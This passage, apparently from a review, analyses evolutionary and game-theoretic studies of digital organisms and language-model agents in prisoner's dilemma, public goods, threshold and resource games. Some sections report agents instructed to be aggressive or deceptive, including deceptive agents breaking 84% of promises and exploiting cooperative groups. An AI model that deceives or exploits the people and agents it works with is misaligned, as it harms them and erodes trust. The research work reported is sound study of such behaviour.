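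"Cooperation" here means only that a program does not steal. The cooperator in this trace destroyed its partner, as every successful copier does. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that cooperators are not harmless, and argue that not stealing is still meaningful because the partner can use the remaining energy later. But if a program overwrites its partner, that energy goes to its own copy. Stealing might help it win the contest, but after a win, each theft of 16 units has cost its two copies 3.2 units. Much of this restraint may therefore save energy for the program's own copy rather than help its partner.

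### Whether defectors settle as a stable minority

Constant mutation could keep defectors rare by breaking stealing code, or stop them from dying out by recreating it. Jha and colleagues therefore ran a version without mutation. They added working copiers and the STEAL instruction, each at 1%, to a population of random code. Defectors stayed below 20% over a million epochs, both when programs met random partners and when they met only their neighbours on a grid. Defectors were significantly less successful with thefts of 32 than with thefts of 16.

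The experiment does not establish that this mixture is stable, although it appears to be. Both types began rare among programs that mostly did not work, so the runs did not test whether each type spreads when it is rare in a settled population of the other. Unfinished copying can also combine parts of two programs, so new types can arise even without mutation.

Jha and colleagues then ran well-mixed populations with six sizes of theft and four levels of efficiency, meaning the fraction of stolen energy that reaches the defector. They did ten runs of each combination, so each average below, taken across the four efficiency levels, covers 40 runs. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages and standard errors, assuming, as is usual, that a standard error is the standard deviation between runs divided by the square root of the number of runs.

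| Energy taken per theft | Average share of defectors | Standard error (points) | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Highest run must reach about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.1% | 3.6 | 23 | 57% |
| 8 | 16.8% | 4.6 | 29 | 66% |
| 16 | 31.3% | 5.2 | 33 | 65% |
| 24 | 7.5% | 2.7 | 17 | 45% |
| 32 | 22.6% | 4.5 | 28 | 58% |
| 64 | 30.0% | 4.1 | 26 | 52% |

The last column gives a lower bound on *M*, the highest share of defectors in any run. Since no run's share exceeds *M*, the average of the squared shares cannot exceed *M* times the average share. The average of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the average, so *M* must be at least the average plus the variance divided by the average. For thefts of 16, this gives 0.313 + 0.105/0.313, or about 0.65.

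The averages therefore hide very different outcomes. Defectors were a majority in at least one run at every theft size except 24. Even at 24, the 40 populations can't all have settled near 7.5% defectors. For example, 36 runs with 2% defectors and four with 57% would produce almost the same average and standard deviation. By Waibel and colleagues' measure, the spread is between 0.32 and 0.61, larger than the 0.204 they found when selection favoured neither behaviour and populations drifted.

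This does not prove that the runs split between two extremes, because shares spread evenly over a wide range could give similar figures. Each row also combines four levels of efficiency, which might have different stable shares of defectors, and populations that cycle would differ if the experimenters counted them at different points in the cycle. Researchers would need the share of defectors over time in each run to tell these explanations apart. The evidence so far supports the claim that defectors were usually a minority, but not that selection held them at a particular level.

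It is also unclear what kept them a minority. Jha and colleagues proposed that defectors which destroy too much energy run out before they finish copying. In their simplified analysis, this happens when

2ε < *L*(1 + (1 − α)δ)

where ε is the energy each program receives, *L* is the number of writes needed for copying, α is the efficiency of stealing and δ is the amount taken with each write. For the 11-byte copier and an efficiency of 80%, the limit is a theft of about 17. That fits the fall between 16 and 32 in the runs without mutation.

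The larger set of runs does not fit this explanation well. At 25% efficiency, the formula gives a limit of about 4.5, so defectors should starve at every tested size except 4. At 95%, the limit is about 67, so they should not starve at any tested size. Yet defectors averaged 21.0% of the population at 25% efficiency and 20.4% at 95%. Jha and colleagues conclude that wasted energy alone cannot explain the result and that the evolution of copying must matter too.

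A change in the rules could also make stealing common. In one variant, programs could give energy away without loss, and the program with more energy always ran first. When each program used its own energy to run instructions, and thefts and gifts were fixed at 16 units, stealing spread through a large part of the population. When the energy came from the owner of the memory in use instead, sharing became dominant. These runs used local partners, so they cannot be compared directly with the well-mixed runs, but they show that whose energy is used for computation can affect which behaviour spreads.

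### Unequal energy and shared tasks

The main experiments also depended on how much energy was available. Jha and colleagues tried supplies between 12 and 64 units before choosing 24. Programs starved before they could copy themselves if there was too little energy, but if there was too much, they got all they needed from the environment, so their treatment of one another mattered less.

When the supply varied from place to place, well-mixed populations collapsed into simple programs with little energy. Populations in which each program met only its four nearest neighbours did much better, with a gap in final energy about nine times the typical variation between runs. Efficient copiers first evolved in the richer areas and then spread into the poorer ones. The reported collapse was in energy and code complexity, so it is not evidence that defectors took over. It does show that a population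 can keep copying itself even when its programs are simple and have little energy.

In another experiment, programs had to earn extra energy by solving arithmetic problems. Each could do a solo task, adding a fixed number to its own input, or a joint task, adding its partner's input to its own. Each earned 6 units of reward if both solved the joint task and 5 if both solved their solo tasks. If they chose differently, the solo solver earned 7 and the joint solver 2. The solo task therefore earned a program more whatever its partner did, but the programs evolved to favour the joint task. Stealing rose while they developed the necessary code, then declined.

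The same caution about the meaning of cooperation applies here. Two joint solvers earn 12 between them, compared with 10 for two solo solvers and 9 for a mixed pair. A program that is likely to overwrite its partner does best if the pair's total is high, since its copies will receive all of it. Communication was also an obstacle, as success at the joint task fell sharply when programs had to discover for themselves how to pass on their inputs.

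### Whether copying comes before or after the payoff

To find out why cooperators did so well, Jha and colleagues built a simpler model of 1,000 agents that always cooperate or always defect. Agents meet at random and keep their energy from one meeting to the next. At each meeting, one agent's strategy replaces the other's, and an agent's chance of winning equals its share of the pair's energy. The payoffs are again those of a prisoner's dilemma:

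| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −2 |
| Defect | 3.5 | −0.5 |

Suppose a cooperator and a defector meet with 10 units of energy each. If they interact before their energy levels decide who copies, the cooperator drops to 8 units and the defector rises to 13.5. The defector then has a 63% chance (13.5/21.5) of winning. In the simulations with this order, defectors took over.

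If the energy levels before the interaction decide the winner, each agent has a 50% chance of winning. The interaction leaves one position with 8 units and the other with 13.5, but the winner's strategy then occupies both, so defecting gives the defector's strategy no advantage in that meeting. Pairs of cooperators gain 4 units per meeting, while pairs of defectors lose 1. Cooperators therefore build up more energy, win more of their later contests and take over the population.

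Cooperation also wins if the copying itself happens before the interaction. Every pair then consists of two cooperators, who earn 2 each, or two defectors, who lose 0.5 each. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1.5 and raises its partner's by 4, so by Hamilton's rule it should spread if relatedness is above 0.375. Relatedness is 0 when agents are paired at random, but copying raises it to 1 before they interact. Jha and colleagues describe their main result as cooperation without assortment, but in this version of the model, copying creates complete assortment after the partners have met.

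The defector's advantage also depends on how large the payoffs are relative to stored energy. If both agents started with 100 units instead of 10, the defector's chance of winning after the interaction would be 51% instead of 63%. Agents started with 10 units in all the simulations that compared the three orders, so it is unclear whether defectors would still take over if agents had large reserves.

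Jha and colleagues also let the order evolve. Each agent inherited a strategy and one of the three orders, and the energy levels determined whose order applied. Cooperation took over when two defectors each lost energy or gained none from interacting. When two defectors gained 1 unit each and a defector gained 5 from a cooperator, cooperators kept a substantial share on average. As in the larger experiments, this is an average over many runs, so individual populations may not have settled at a mixture.

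### Agents that cannot overwrite one another

Most AI agents cannot replace a partner's code during a meeting. At the ticket site, the assistants compete first, and some owners copy a rival's settings only after comparing the results. In the simplified model, defectors take over when events happen in this order. The low level of stealing in *Tapes Together Strong* is therefore weak evidence that restraint would survive among such assistants.

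Some arrangements are closer to the orders that favour cooperation. For example, a company might install one successful configuration in a whole team before the team starts work, so that copies interact with each other. Jha and colleagues compare the open memory in their experiment to AI agents that share prompts and the software around their models. An agent that could rewrite another agent's prompt and take over its budget would have a reason not to waste that budget beforehand, though the other agent's owner would probably not consider the takeover cooperative.

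Jha and colleagues say that researchers still need to test the range between fully shared and fully private computation. Tierra falls within that range, because its programs could read and run one another's code but could not overwrite a living neighbour. This makes it a better match than either extreme for agents that use each other's published tools and outputs. Parasites evolved in Tierra from a single mutation, and cheaters invaded cooperative groups when they formed.

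## Language-model strategies under selection in two-player games

A language model can write a strategy for a game before it plays. Researchers can turn the text into a program, let many such programs play one another, and copy those that earn the most. These programs cannot overwrite one another, so copying comes after the payoffs. In Jha and colleagues' simplified model, defectors took over when events happened in this order. But in the experiments below, the same two players meet for many rounds and remember what happened, so they can retaliate.

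### Aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. Each request named one of three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative or neutral. The models wrote 25 strategies for each attitude in English, and ChatGPT-4o turned them all into Python programs. The requests came in three styles:

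- Default describes the game in the language of game theory.
- Prose describes a real-world dilemma with the same structure, such as a trade negotiation, and brings in the game only after the model has chosen an approach.
- Refine starts from a Default strategy and asks the model to criticise and rewrite it.

Twelve agents, each with a fixed attitude, then play against one another. For every match, an agent picks one of the 25 strategies for its attitude at random and uses it for 1,000 rounds. A Moran process, with total payoff as fitness, then copies and replaces agents until all twelve have the same attitude. Copies inherit only the attitude, so selection cannot favour one aggressive strategy over another.

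Cooperative and neutral strategies behaved almost identically. Both usually began by cooperating and then broadly followed tit-for-tat. With ChatGPT-4o and the Default prompt, they cooperated with one another in at least 99% of rounds, while aggressive strategies cooperated in 26% to 30%. So when neutral strategies win, the winning behavior is conditional cooperation.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and raised the number of runs per condition from 100 to 500, for 24,000 runs in all. Half the conditions began with four agents of each attitude, and the other half with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents. Half the conditions also had noise, a 10% chance that any move is switched to its opposite. The table gives the share of runs in which the aggressive attitude took over.

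| Model | Prompt | Equal shares | Equal shares, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Default | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| | Prose | 5% | 28% | 32% | 64% |
| | Refine | 23% | 29% | 59% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Default | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| | Prose | 24% | 40% | 65% | 77% |
| | Refine | 21% | 36% | 56% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Default | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
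| | Prose | 19% | 36% | 60% | 70% |
| | Refine | 27% | 32% | 62% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Default | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| | Prose | 12% | 31% | 46% | 66% |
| | Refine | 4% | 25% | 28% | 60% |
| Luck alone | | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Without noise, aggressive agents never did better than chance, even when they began as two thirds of the population. When all attitudes started with equal shares, cooperative agents won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and neutral agents won most often in the other two.

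Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the company behind a model predicts the outcome better than the model's generation does. The wording of the prompt seems to matter at least as much. With an aggressive majority and no noise, Claude's figure ranges from 12% to 59% across the three prompts, while the four models range from 12% to 36% under the Default prompt. Each company's own model coded its strategies, so some differences between companies may reflect programming skill. Rankings also vary between games. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model here, but an older OpenAI model came last in an experiment with donations, and newer models made collective outcomes worse in a study of hundreds of agents.

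### Whether the payoffs allow a mixture

Each run continues to fixation, the point at which one attitude has taken over the whole population, so none of them could have ended in a lasting mixture. For Claude with the Default prompt, the cooperative attitude won 49% of runs. This means that 49% of the populations ended up entirely cooperative, not that half the agents in a typical population cooperated.

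The payoffs can show whether a mixture would last in a larger population. Every round is a prisoner's dilemma, but an agent's attitude affects the whole match, so the relevant payoff is the average over 1,000 rounds. Cooperative agents earn an average of R per round against each other, and aggressive agents earn P. When the two attitudes meet, the aggressive agent earns T and the cooperative agent earns S. As before, a stable mixture requires both S − P and T − R to be positive.

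Zúñiga Bolívar published these averages for games without noise but did not calculate the rest point, *x*\*. The results below come from applying the earlier formula to the published payoffs and are not part of the study.

| Model | Prompt | S − P | T − R | Expected result in a large population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Default | 0.890 | −1.089 | Cooperation takes over |
| | Prose | 0.265 | −1.083 | Cooperation takes over |
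| | Refine | 0.340 | −0.177 | Cooperation takes over |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Default | 0.007 | −1.756 | Cooperation takes over |
| | Prose | −0.305 | −0.778 | Bistable: cooperation needs 28% |
| | Refine | −0.016 | −0.710 | Bistable: cooperation needs 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Default | 0.405 | −0.598 | Cooperation takes over |
| | Prose | −0.307 | −1.008 | Bistable: cooperation needs 23% |
| | Refine | 0.100 | −0.280 | Cooperation takes over |
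| GPT-5.4 Mini | Default | 0.057 | −1.921 | Cooperation takes over |
| | Prose | 0.412 | −0.519 | Cooperation takes over |
| | Refine | 0.277 | −1.419 | Cooperation takes over |

None of the twelve pairings allows a stable mixture, because T − R is negative in all of them. Nine favour cooperation from any starting share, and three are bistable. For two Gemini 2.5 Flash prompts, S − P is so close to zero that a different set of strategies might have reversed its sign. A reversal would create or remove a small barrier to cooperation but would not produce a stable mixture.

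Aggression fails against cooperative agents because they retaliate. An aggressive agent gains 2 points by defecting in the first round, or only 0.002 per round over a 1,000-round match, then loses far more as its partner stops cooperating. The payoffs in Willis and colleagues' original study lead to the same conclusion. None of their six combinations allows a stable mixture. Two are bistable, so the strategy that takes over depends on the starting population. Both use the Default prompt, and cooperation spreads if it starts above about 22% of the population for ChatGPT-4o and 9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

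These calculations also match the simulated results fairly well. Suppose we count neutral agents as cooperative and start the Moran process with eight aggressive agents and four cooperative ones. With the payoffs for Claude under the Default prompt, aggression should take over in 13% of runs, and it did so in 12% of the simulated runs. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with the Prose prompt, the calculated figure is 64% and the simulated figure is 65%.

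Many of the aggressive agents' wins were therefore due to luck. In a population of 120 with the same starting shares, Claude's aggressive agents would almost never win under the Default prompt. Gemini's Prose runs came out close to chance because a third of the agents were non-aggressive at the start, which is near the 28% needed for cooperation.

More effective aggressive strategies could change this conclusion. A stable mixture requires that S exceed P and that aggressive agents earn more from cooperative agents than cooperative agents earn from each other. The first condition holds in the nine pairings where cooperation spreads from any start, because aggressive agents do badly against one another, while cooperative agents can get some cooperation out of them. If someone wrote an aggressive strategy that met the second condition and kept S above P, the population would settle at a mixture.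 Claude's refined strategies came closest, earning 2.82 per round from cooperative agents, who earned 3.00 from each other. Selection could not improve on these strategies in the experiments because the set of strategies was fixed.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, later tested four Chinese models and had GPT-5.4 Mini write the code for all of them, which removes differences in programming skill. The same calculation gives no stable mixture in these twelve pairings either. In eight of them, cooperation spreads from any starting share. In three others, it spreads only if cooperators start above a certain share of the population, which is about 29% for GLM-5.1 with the Prose prompt, 15% for DeepSeek V4 Pro with the same prompt, and 6% for GLM-5.1 with Refine. In the last, Qwen3-Max with the Default prompt, S and P are equal to within rounding.

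Zúñiga Bolívar also had a different model recode about a tenth of the strategies. With equal starting shares, how often aggressive strategies won changed by at most 4 percentage points, but the most frequent winner switched between cooperative and neutral in five of the twelve combinations. The finding that aggression does poorly without noise is therefore much more reliable than any count of how often cooperative strategies beat neutral ones.

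### The effects of noise and refinement

When populations started with equal shares, aggressive agents won more often with noise than without it in all twelve combinations tabulated above. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise can hide aggression, because a partner cannot tell whether a defection was deliberate. Cooperative agents also lower their payoffs when they punish each other's accidental defections. With the Default prompt, cooperative Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned 2.99 per round from one another without noise and 2.07 with it.

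Even with noise, cooperative agents in Willis and colleagues' games did at least as well as aggressive ones against every type of partner, though their advantage was sometimes only 0.03 points per round. When differences are this small, luck mostly decides the winner, and luck alone would give aggressive agents a third of the victories when all types start with equal shares. Aggressive agents won more than a third of the time in only three of the twelve combinations in Zúñiga Bolívar's first study: Gemini 2.5 Flash with Prose, Gemini 2.5 Flash with Refine, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Prose. The same three are bistable without noise.

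The Chinese models fared worse. In seven of twelve combinations, aggression won more than a third of the noisy runs that started from equal shares. The largest change was for Qwen3-Max with the Default prompt, where aggression won 1% of runs without noise and 44% with it. In the games without noise, its cooperative strategies had cooperated with aggressive partners in about one round out of 1,000. Strategies this unforgiving depend heavily on their partners never making mistakes.

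Refinement also helped aggressive agents. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its strategies, aggressive agents' average payoff rose from 61% to 91% of the cooperative agents' average. Starting from equal shares, they won 23% of the time, up from 2%. Willis and colleagues had warned that refinement could be dangerous in this way, because people would use it simply to get better strategies.

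However, the refined strategies that won were much less aggressive. Two aggressive Claude agents earned 1.00 per round from each other with the Default prompt, which means they always defected. With Refine they earned 2.43. A takeover by aggressive agents would therefore lower the population's payoff by about 2 points per round under Default but only 0.6 under Refine. Counting victories by attitude makes refinement look worse than it is, because agents labelled aggressive behave less aggressively after refinement. Refinement also raised aggressive victories very little for GPT-5.4 Mini, from 2% to 4%, and the cooperative attitude won 70% of runs, the highest figure in the study.

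### Models that choose each move

Models may play differently when they choose each move during the match. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments in which models saw the history of a match before choosing each move. Six of the tournaments had 24 agents, made up of two copies each of ten classic strategies, a Google model and an OpenAI model. After each of five phases, types with above-average scores gained copies and types with below-average scores lost them.

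The main variable was the chance that a match would end after each round. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat can resist constant defection only if that chance is below 50%. Chances of 10% and 25% meet this condition, but 75% does not.

The results fit this prediction. At 75%, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated on only 2% of its moves and grew from two copies to 16. GPT-4o mini cooperated on 96% of its moves and had disappeared by the third phase. The other eight survivors were copies of Suspicious Tit-for-Tat, which defects first and then repeats its partner's previous move. The two surviving types defect against each other throughout, so the population was not a mixture of cooperation and selfishness.

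Gemini cooperated on 85% of its moves when the chance of a match ending after each round was 10%, and on 77% when it was 25%. So a population could shift from cooperation toward selfishness if its matches became shorter, even if its mix of agents stayed the same. Selection among models would then explain only part of the agents' behavior.

With newer models and an ending chance of 25%, the shares did not change in five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe this as a stable equilibrium, but rounding in their copying method could also explain it. They multiplied each type's number of copies by the square of its relative score and rounded to a whole number. A type with two copies had to score about 12% above average to gain one, or 13% below average to lose one. Types could therefore differ in fitness without any change in their numbers. They also did not disturb the shares to test whether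 they would return to their earlier values.

Ten of the original twelve types also survived five phases at 10% with the newer models. Most of these strategies cooperate with one another and earn similar scores, so selection favors none of them strongly. In a tournament among models from three companies, a classic strategy that infers its partner's type, and a random player, only the random player died out. The language models cooperated on 92% to 96% of their moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, so small differences between the survivors may be due to luck.

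### Personalities that mutate

Cycles need new variants and enough time, and five phases or a run to fixation don't provide enough of either. An earlier model from Nagoya University, described in Suzuki and Arita (2023), *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*, had both. Each of its 30 agents has a one-sentence personality that serves as its gene, such as "Open to team efforts, but self-interest frequently overrides collective goals."

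The language model Llama 2 reads each agent's sentence and chooses a move for each of the 16 possible histories of the last two rounds. Agents play matches of 20 rounds, and those with higher payoffs leave more offspring. In 5% of births, Llama 2 rephrases the parent's sentence to sound either slightly more cooperative or slightly more selfish, chosen at random. The process lasts 1,000 generations.

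The populations swung repeatedly between cooperative and selfish personalities. In the journal version, Suzuki and Arita (2024) describe one of 15 trials in detail. Cooperation stayed near 5% of moves until about generation 300, rose to 55% by generation 350, and then fell to 40%. It reached 75% around generation 850, then dropped to 15% within about 50 generations as a personality that put its own success first spread among the cooperators.

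This trial was more eventful than most. Across all 15 trials, agents cooperated on 31% of moves on average, and the most common level was about 18%. Populations usually stayed mostly selfish, with occasional rises in cooperation. Suzuki and Arita also ran a version that used the 16 moves themselves as genes, and average cooperation was 50%. Changing a few words in a personality sentence can alter many moves at once, which may explain why the populations with these sentences changed little for long periods and then shifted abruptly.

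Both versions included selection, so comparing them does not show how much of the swinging was due to selection. Random mutation alone can move a population of 30 a long way. A version with random copying, like the one Pilgrim and colleagues ran in their simulated market, would help to separate the two effects.

The words in an agent's personality description were also an unreliable guide to its behaviour. "Caring" and "genuinely" were among the words most associated with successful defection, because they appeared in sentences about agents that put their own growth first while caring about others' feelings. Someone trying to remove selfish agents by reading their instructions could easily miss these agents.

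### Agents that read each other's code

An agent could protect itself better by checking what its partner will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) let agents read one another's programs. The language model Kimi K2 wrote the programs under three instructions: to maximise its payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting its partner, or to use deception where that helped. Each pair played ten contests of ten rounds. Before writing each new program, an agent could read its partner's previous one, and while running, its program could examine the partner's current code.

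Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average payoffs into the replicator equation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population had two stable end states, one with only cooperative agents and one with only deceptive agents, so open code did not prevent deception from lasting once established.

The result was different in the Coin Game, where agents that simply maximised their payoff took over from every starting mixture. In this game, two players collect coins on a grid. A player earns a point for taking any coin, but the other player loses two points if the coin is their colour. Tit-for-tat is simple to program and widely discussed in writing that models learn from, whereas cooperation in the Coin Game requires a program that plans movements. So which type wins may depend on how hard it is to write a good cooperative strategy, as well as on the game's payoffs.

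Programs also examined their partner's code much less after the first contest, once agents could learn from past results instead. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents moved towards simple strategies based on the history of play. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from ordinary reciprocity, which agents can practise without seeing each other's code.

### Agents that send messages

Most agents will know each other by what they say and do, not by their code. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) assigned one of three characters to agents running Gemma 3, a small Google model. Neutral agents maximise their payoff, benevolent agents avoid deceiving or exploiting others, and deceptive agents mislead others for gain. Pairs played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and each move had a 10% chance of being reversed. In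 half the games, the agents could also send each other messages.

Honest messages helped agents recover from accidents. Neutral agents returned to cooperation after 22% of mutual defections when they could talk, compared with 9% when they could not. Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, and their partners eventually defected against them.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues applied the replicator equation to the average payoffs to see which character selection would favour, repeating the calculation 2,000 times with resampled games. Without messages, different types could take over depending on their starting shares. With messages, the population moved towards being entirely benevolent in 70% of the calculations, and deceptive agents died out. Rest points with all three types were rare with or without messages, and they were saddles, so most small disturbances would move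 the population away from them.

The benevolent agents won without being very cooperative. They were honest, but they intended to cooperate in only 33% of rounds. They earned 2.34 per round against neutral agents, while neutral agents earned 2.33 against one another, so benevolent agents could spread in a neutral population. But a population of benevolent agents earned only 1.90. Selection for the more honest type would therefore lower everyone's payoff, although a difference of 0.01 over a limited number of games is weak evidence that this type would spread at all.

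Reciprocity works in these games because an agent can stop cooperating with one partner without hurting anyone else. Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested a four-player game without that option, in which agents either harvest apples or do cleaning that earns them nothing but keeps the apples growing for everyone. A lone deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 per round to their 2.14 when agents could not exchange messages, and 7.13 to their 1.38 when they could. A lone benevolent agent among three deceptive ones earned less than they did, with or without messages. Messages had helped to drive out deceivers in pairs, but they made the group easier to exploit because its members could not stop cleaning for the deceiver without also stopping for one another.

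## Language-model populations sharing a common resource

With most shared resources, as in the apple game, retaliating against an agent that takes too much also harms the agents that hold back. At the ticket site, an assistant that responds to another's grabbing by doing the same slows down the restrained assistants as well as the one that grabbed first.

### Why groups are harder than pairs

The public goods game is the common-pool game described earlier, without the option of staying out. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* uses a version in which each of *n* players has 1 point per round to keep or contribute, and the game doubles the contributions before dividing them equally among all *n*. A contributor gets back 2/*n* of its own point, so contributing lowers its payoff by 0.5 in a group of 4 and by about 0.97 in a group of 64. In both groups, each player earns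 2 points if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does.

The game lasts 20 rounds, so players can react to one another. But they are anonymous, and each sees only how many others contributed in the previous round. If cooperators contribute in the first round and continue only as long as everyone else does, a lone defector in a group of 4 earns 2.5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 19. Its total is 21.5, compared with the 40 it would have earned by contributing in every round.

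This threat is strong, but a single defector also ends cooperation for the whole group. Contributing in the first round costs 1 − 2/*n*, while a group without defectors gives each member an extra point in each of the other 19 rounds. If *x* is the share of cooperators and everyone else always defects, cooperators do better when

*x*^(*n* − 1) > (1 − 2/*n*)/19

The left side is the chance that a cooperator's group contains only cooperators. The population is bistable in groups of both 4 and 64. In groups of 4, cooperation spreads if it starts above about 30% of the population, but in groups of 64 it must start above about 95%.

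A more lenient rule keeps cooperation going despite a few defectors, but it also lets them profit. The study includes a typical strategy from each of its three models, written when the model was asked to favour the group. In a group of 4, all three strategies keep contributing when one other player defects, so the defector earns 2.5 per round while each contributor earns 1.5. In a group of 64, Claude's strategy starts withholding contributions only when there are more than 31 defectors.

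Cooperation can also decline within a single game, before any selection takes place. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), language models played ten rounds of a public goods game. They contributed roughly 40% to 60% of the time at first, then contributed less.

### Hundreds of assistants and their imitators

The study of hundreds of agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. For each of three games, every model described 512 strategies with a Collective attitude, which puts the group first, and 512 with a Selfish one. The researchers used four words for each attitude, such as "prosocial" and "benevolent" for Collective, so that the results would not depend on a single word. Each model then turned its own descriptions into code, producing 9,216 programs.

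The public goods game was one of the three games. In the threshold game, a player again keeps or contributes 1 point per round, and everyone receives 2 points if at least half the group contributes. In the resource game, players harvest from a stock that regrows, and a restrained player takes half as much as a greedy one. The stock returns to its full size each round if everyone is restrained, but it is gone after one round and never recovers if everyone is greedy.

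The researchers first mixed each model's Collective and Selfish strategies in groups of up to 256. Gemini's strategies were the most robust to a growing share of Selfish players, particularly in the public goods game. They attribute this largely to Gemini's Selfish strategies, which were far more likely than the other models' to cooperate in the first round.

They then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. The users' assistants play in randomly formed groups of 4 or 64. Each user compares payoffs with another user picked at random and may switch to that user's model and attitude, with the chance of switching rising with the difference in payoff. Users do not copy the strategy itself because they usually can't see it.

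The table shows the final averages when each assistant played 16 games between updates. With four games, the results were almost the same. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Group size | Collective share | Most common type | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | Claude Selfish and Gemini Selfish, 26% each | 63% |
| Public goods | 64 | 10% | GPT Selfish, 66% | 4% |
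| Threshold | 4 | 19% | Claude Selfish, 37% | 57% |
| Threshold | 64 | 9% | GPT Selfish, 79% | 23% |
| Resource | 4 | 54% | Gemini Collective and Gemini Selfish, 42% each | 90% |
| Resource | 64 | 20% | Claude Selfish, 36% | 14% |

Selfish assistants became the majority in every game with groups of 64, and welfare was low. Groups of 4 did much better, even in the two games where most assistants were Selfish.

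The assistants' attitudes only roughly predict their behaviour. In the public goods game, welfare equals the share of moves that are contributions. With groups of 4, that share was 63%, although only 40% of assistants were Collective. Even if the Collective assistants always contributed, the Selfish ones must have contributed on at least 38% of their moves. With groups of 64, contributions fell to 4% while 10% of assistants were still Collective, so the Collective assistants contributed on at most 40% of their moves. Many had presumably stopped because too few others were contributing.

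The resource game favors small groups the most because a greedy player soon suffers from the damage it does. Suppose one player in a group of 4 is greedy for all 20 rounds and the others are always restrained. Under the study's formulas, the stock drops to 84% of its full size after one round and to less than half by the end. The greedy player earns about 46 points, instead of the 40 it would have earned by showing restraint. In a group of 64, the stock stays above 98% of its full size, and the greedy player earns about 79 points.

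### Whether selection held the mixtures in place

Both attitudes survived in every row of the table, but they could do so without settling into a stable mixture. With only two attitudes, random copying and mutation alone would produce an average of 50% Collective assistants. The figures are also averages over many runs, so individual populations may have ended up far from them.

The researchers repeated the simulations with a quarter of the usual selection strength and with four times the usual strength, using four games per update. These are the Collective shares:

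| Game | Group size | Weak selection | Usual selection | Strong selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 53% | 40% | 18% |
| Public goods | 64 | 23% | 10% | 4% |
| Threshold | 4 | 26% | 19% | 24% |
| Threshold | 64 | 24% | 9% | 3% |
| Resource | 4 | 61% | 54% | 12% |
| Resource | 64 | 36% | 20% | 6% |

If selection favoured whichever attitude was rarer, stronger selection should not drive one of them towards extinction. But in five of the six rows, the Collective share falls steeply as selection gets stronger, so the mixtures in these rows look more like a result of weak selection and mutation than a balance.

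In the resource game with groups of 4, the decline did no harm. Under strong selection, Gemini's Selfish strategies made up 87% of the population, and welfare was 94%, higher than under weak selection. In small groups, these strategies limit harvesting enough to preserve the stock, so counting attitudes alone would give a misleading picture of how well this population managed its resource.

### The threshold game

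The threshold game with groups of 4 is the exception, and it is also where there is the best theoretical reason to expect a mixture of contributors and free riders. If two players contribute, which is enough to reach the threshold, they earn 2 each and the two free riders earn 3 each. A contributor who stopped would get 1, and a free rider who started contributing would get 2, so nobody gains by switching.

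This balance depends on players thinking through what would happen if they switched strategies. A player who only imitates better performers sees that free riders have 3 points and contributors have 2, and copies the free riders.

An assistant's contribution makes a difference only if exactly one of the other three in its group contributes. When groups are formed at random and each of the others contributes with the same probability, the chance of this is at most 44%, so the expected gain is at most 0.89 points. That is less than the 1 point an assistant gives up by contributing. In groups of 64, the chance is at most about 10%. Selection would therefore eliminate assistants that always contribute, even though a fixed group with exactly two contributors is stable. A mixture can last under these rules only if strategies respond to earlier rounds.

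Something like this seems to have happened in the groups of 4. Their welfare of 57% means the group earned about 7 points per round in total. A group earns between 8 and 10 points in a successful round and 3 or 4 in a failed one, so between half and four fifths of rounds must have succeeded. But if 19% of assistants are Collective, only about one random group in six contains two or more of them. In all other groups, success required at least one Selfish assistant to contribute.

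Contributing and free riding coexisted in small groups, and many assistants probably did some of each. The study's best evidence of a stable mixture is that the Collective share stayed between 19% and 26% while selection strength varied sixteenfold. This evidence is indirect because the researchers did not disturb the shares to see whether they would return to their earlier levels. Groups also did not settle at the exact number of contributors required, which would have given them 100% welfare.

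No such mixture appeared in groups of 64. Their welfare of 23% was higher than the 4% in the public goods game but slightly below the 24% that a group would score if nobody contributed. The study reports that these groups never averted the disaster. Judging by the scores, only about two members contributed per round when 32 were needed, so their points were wasted.

### Comparing oneself with the group or with the population

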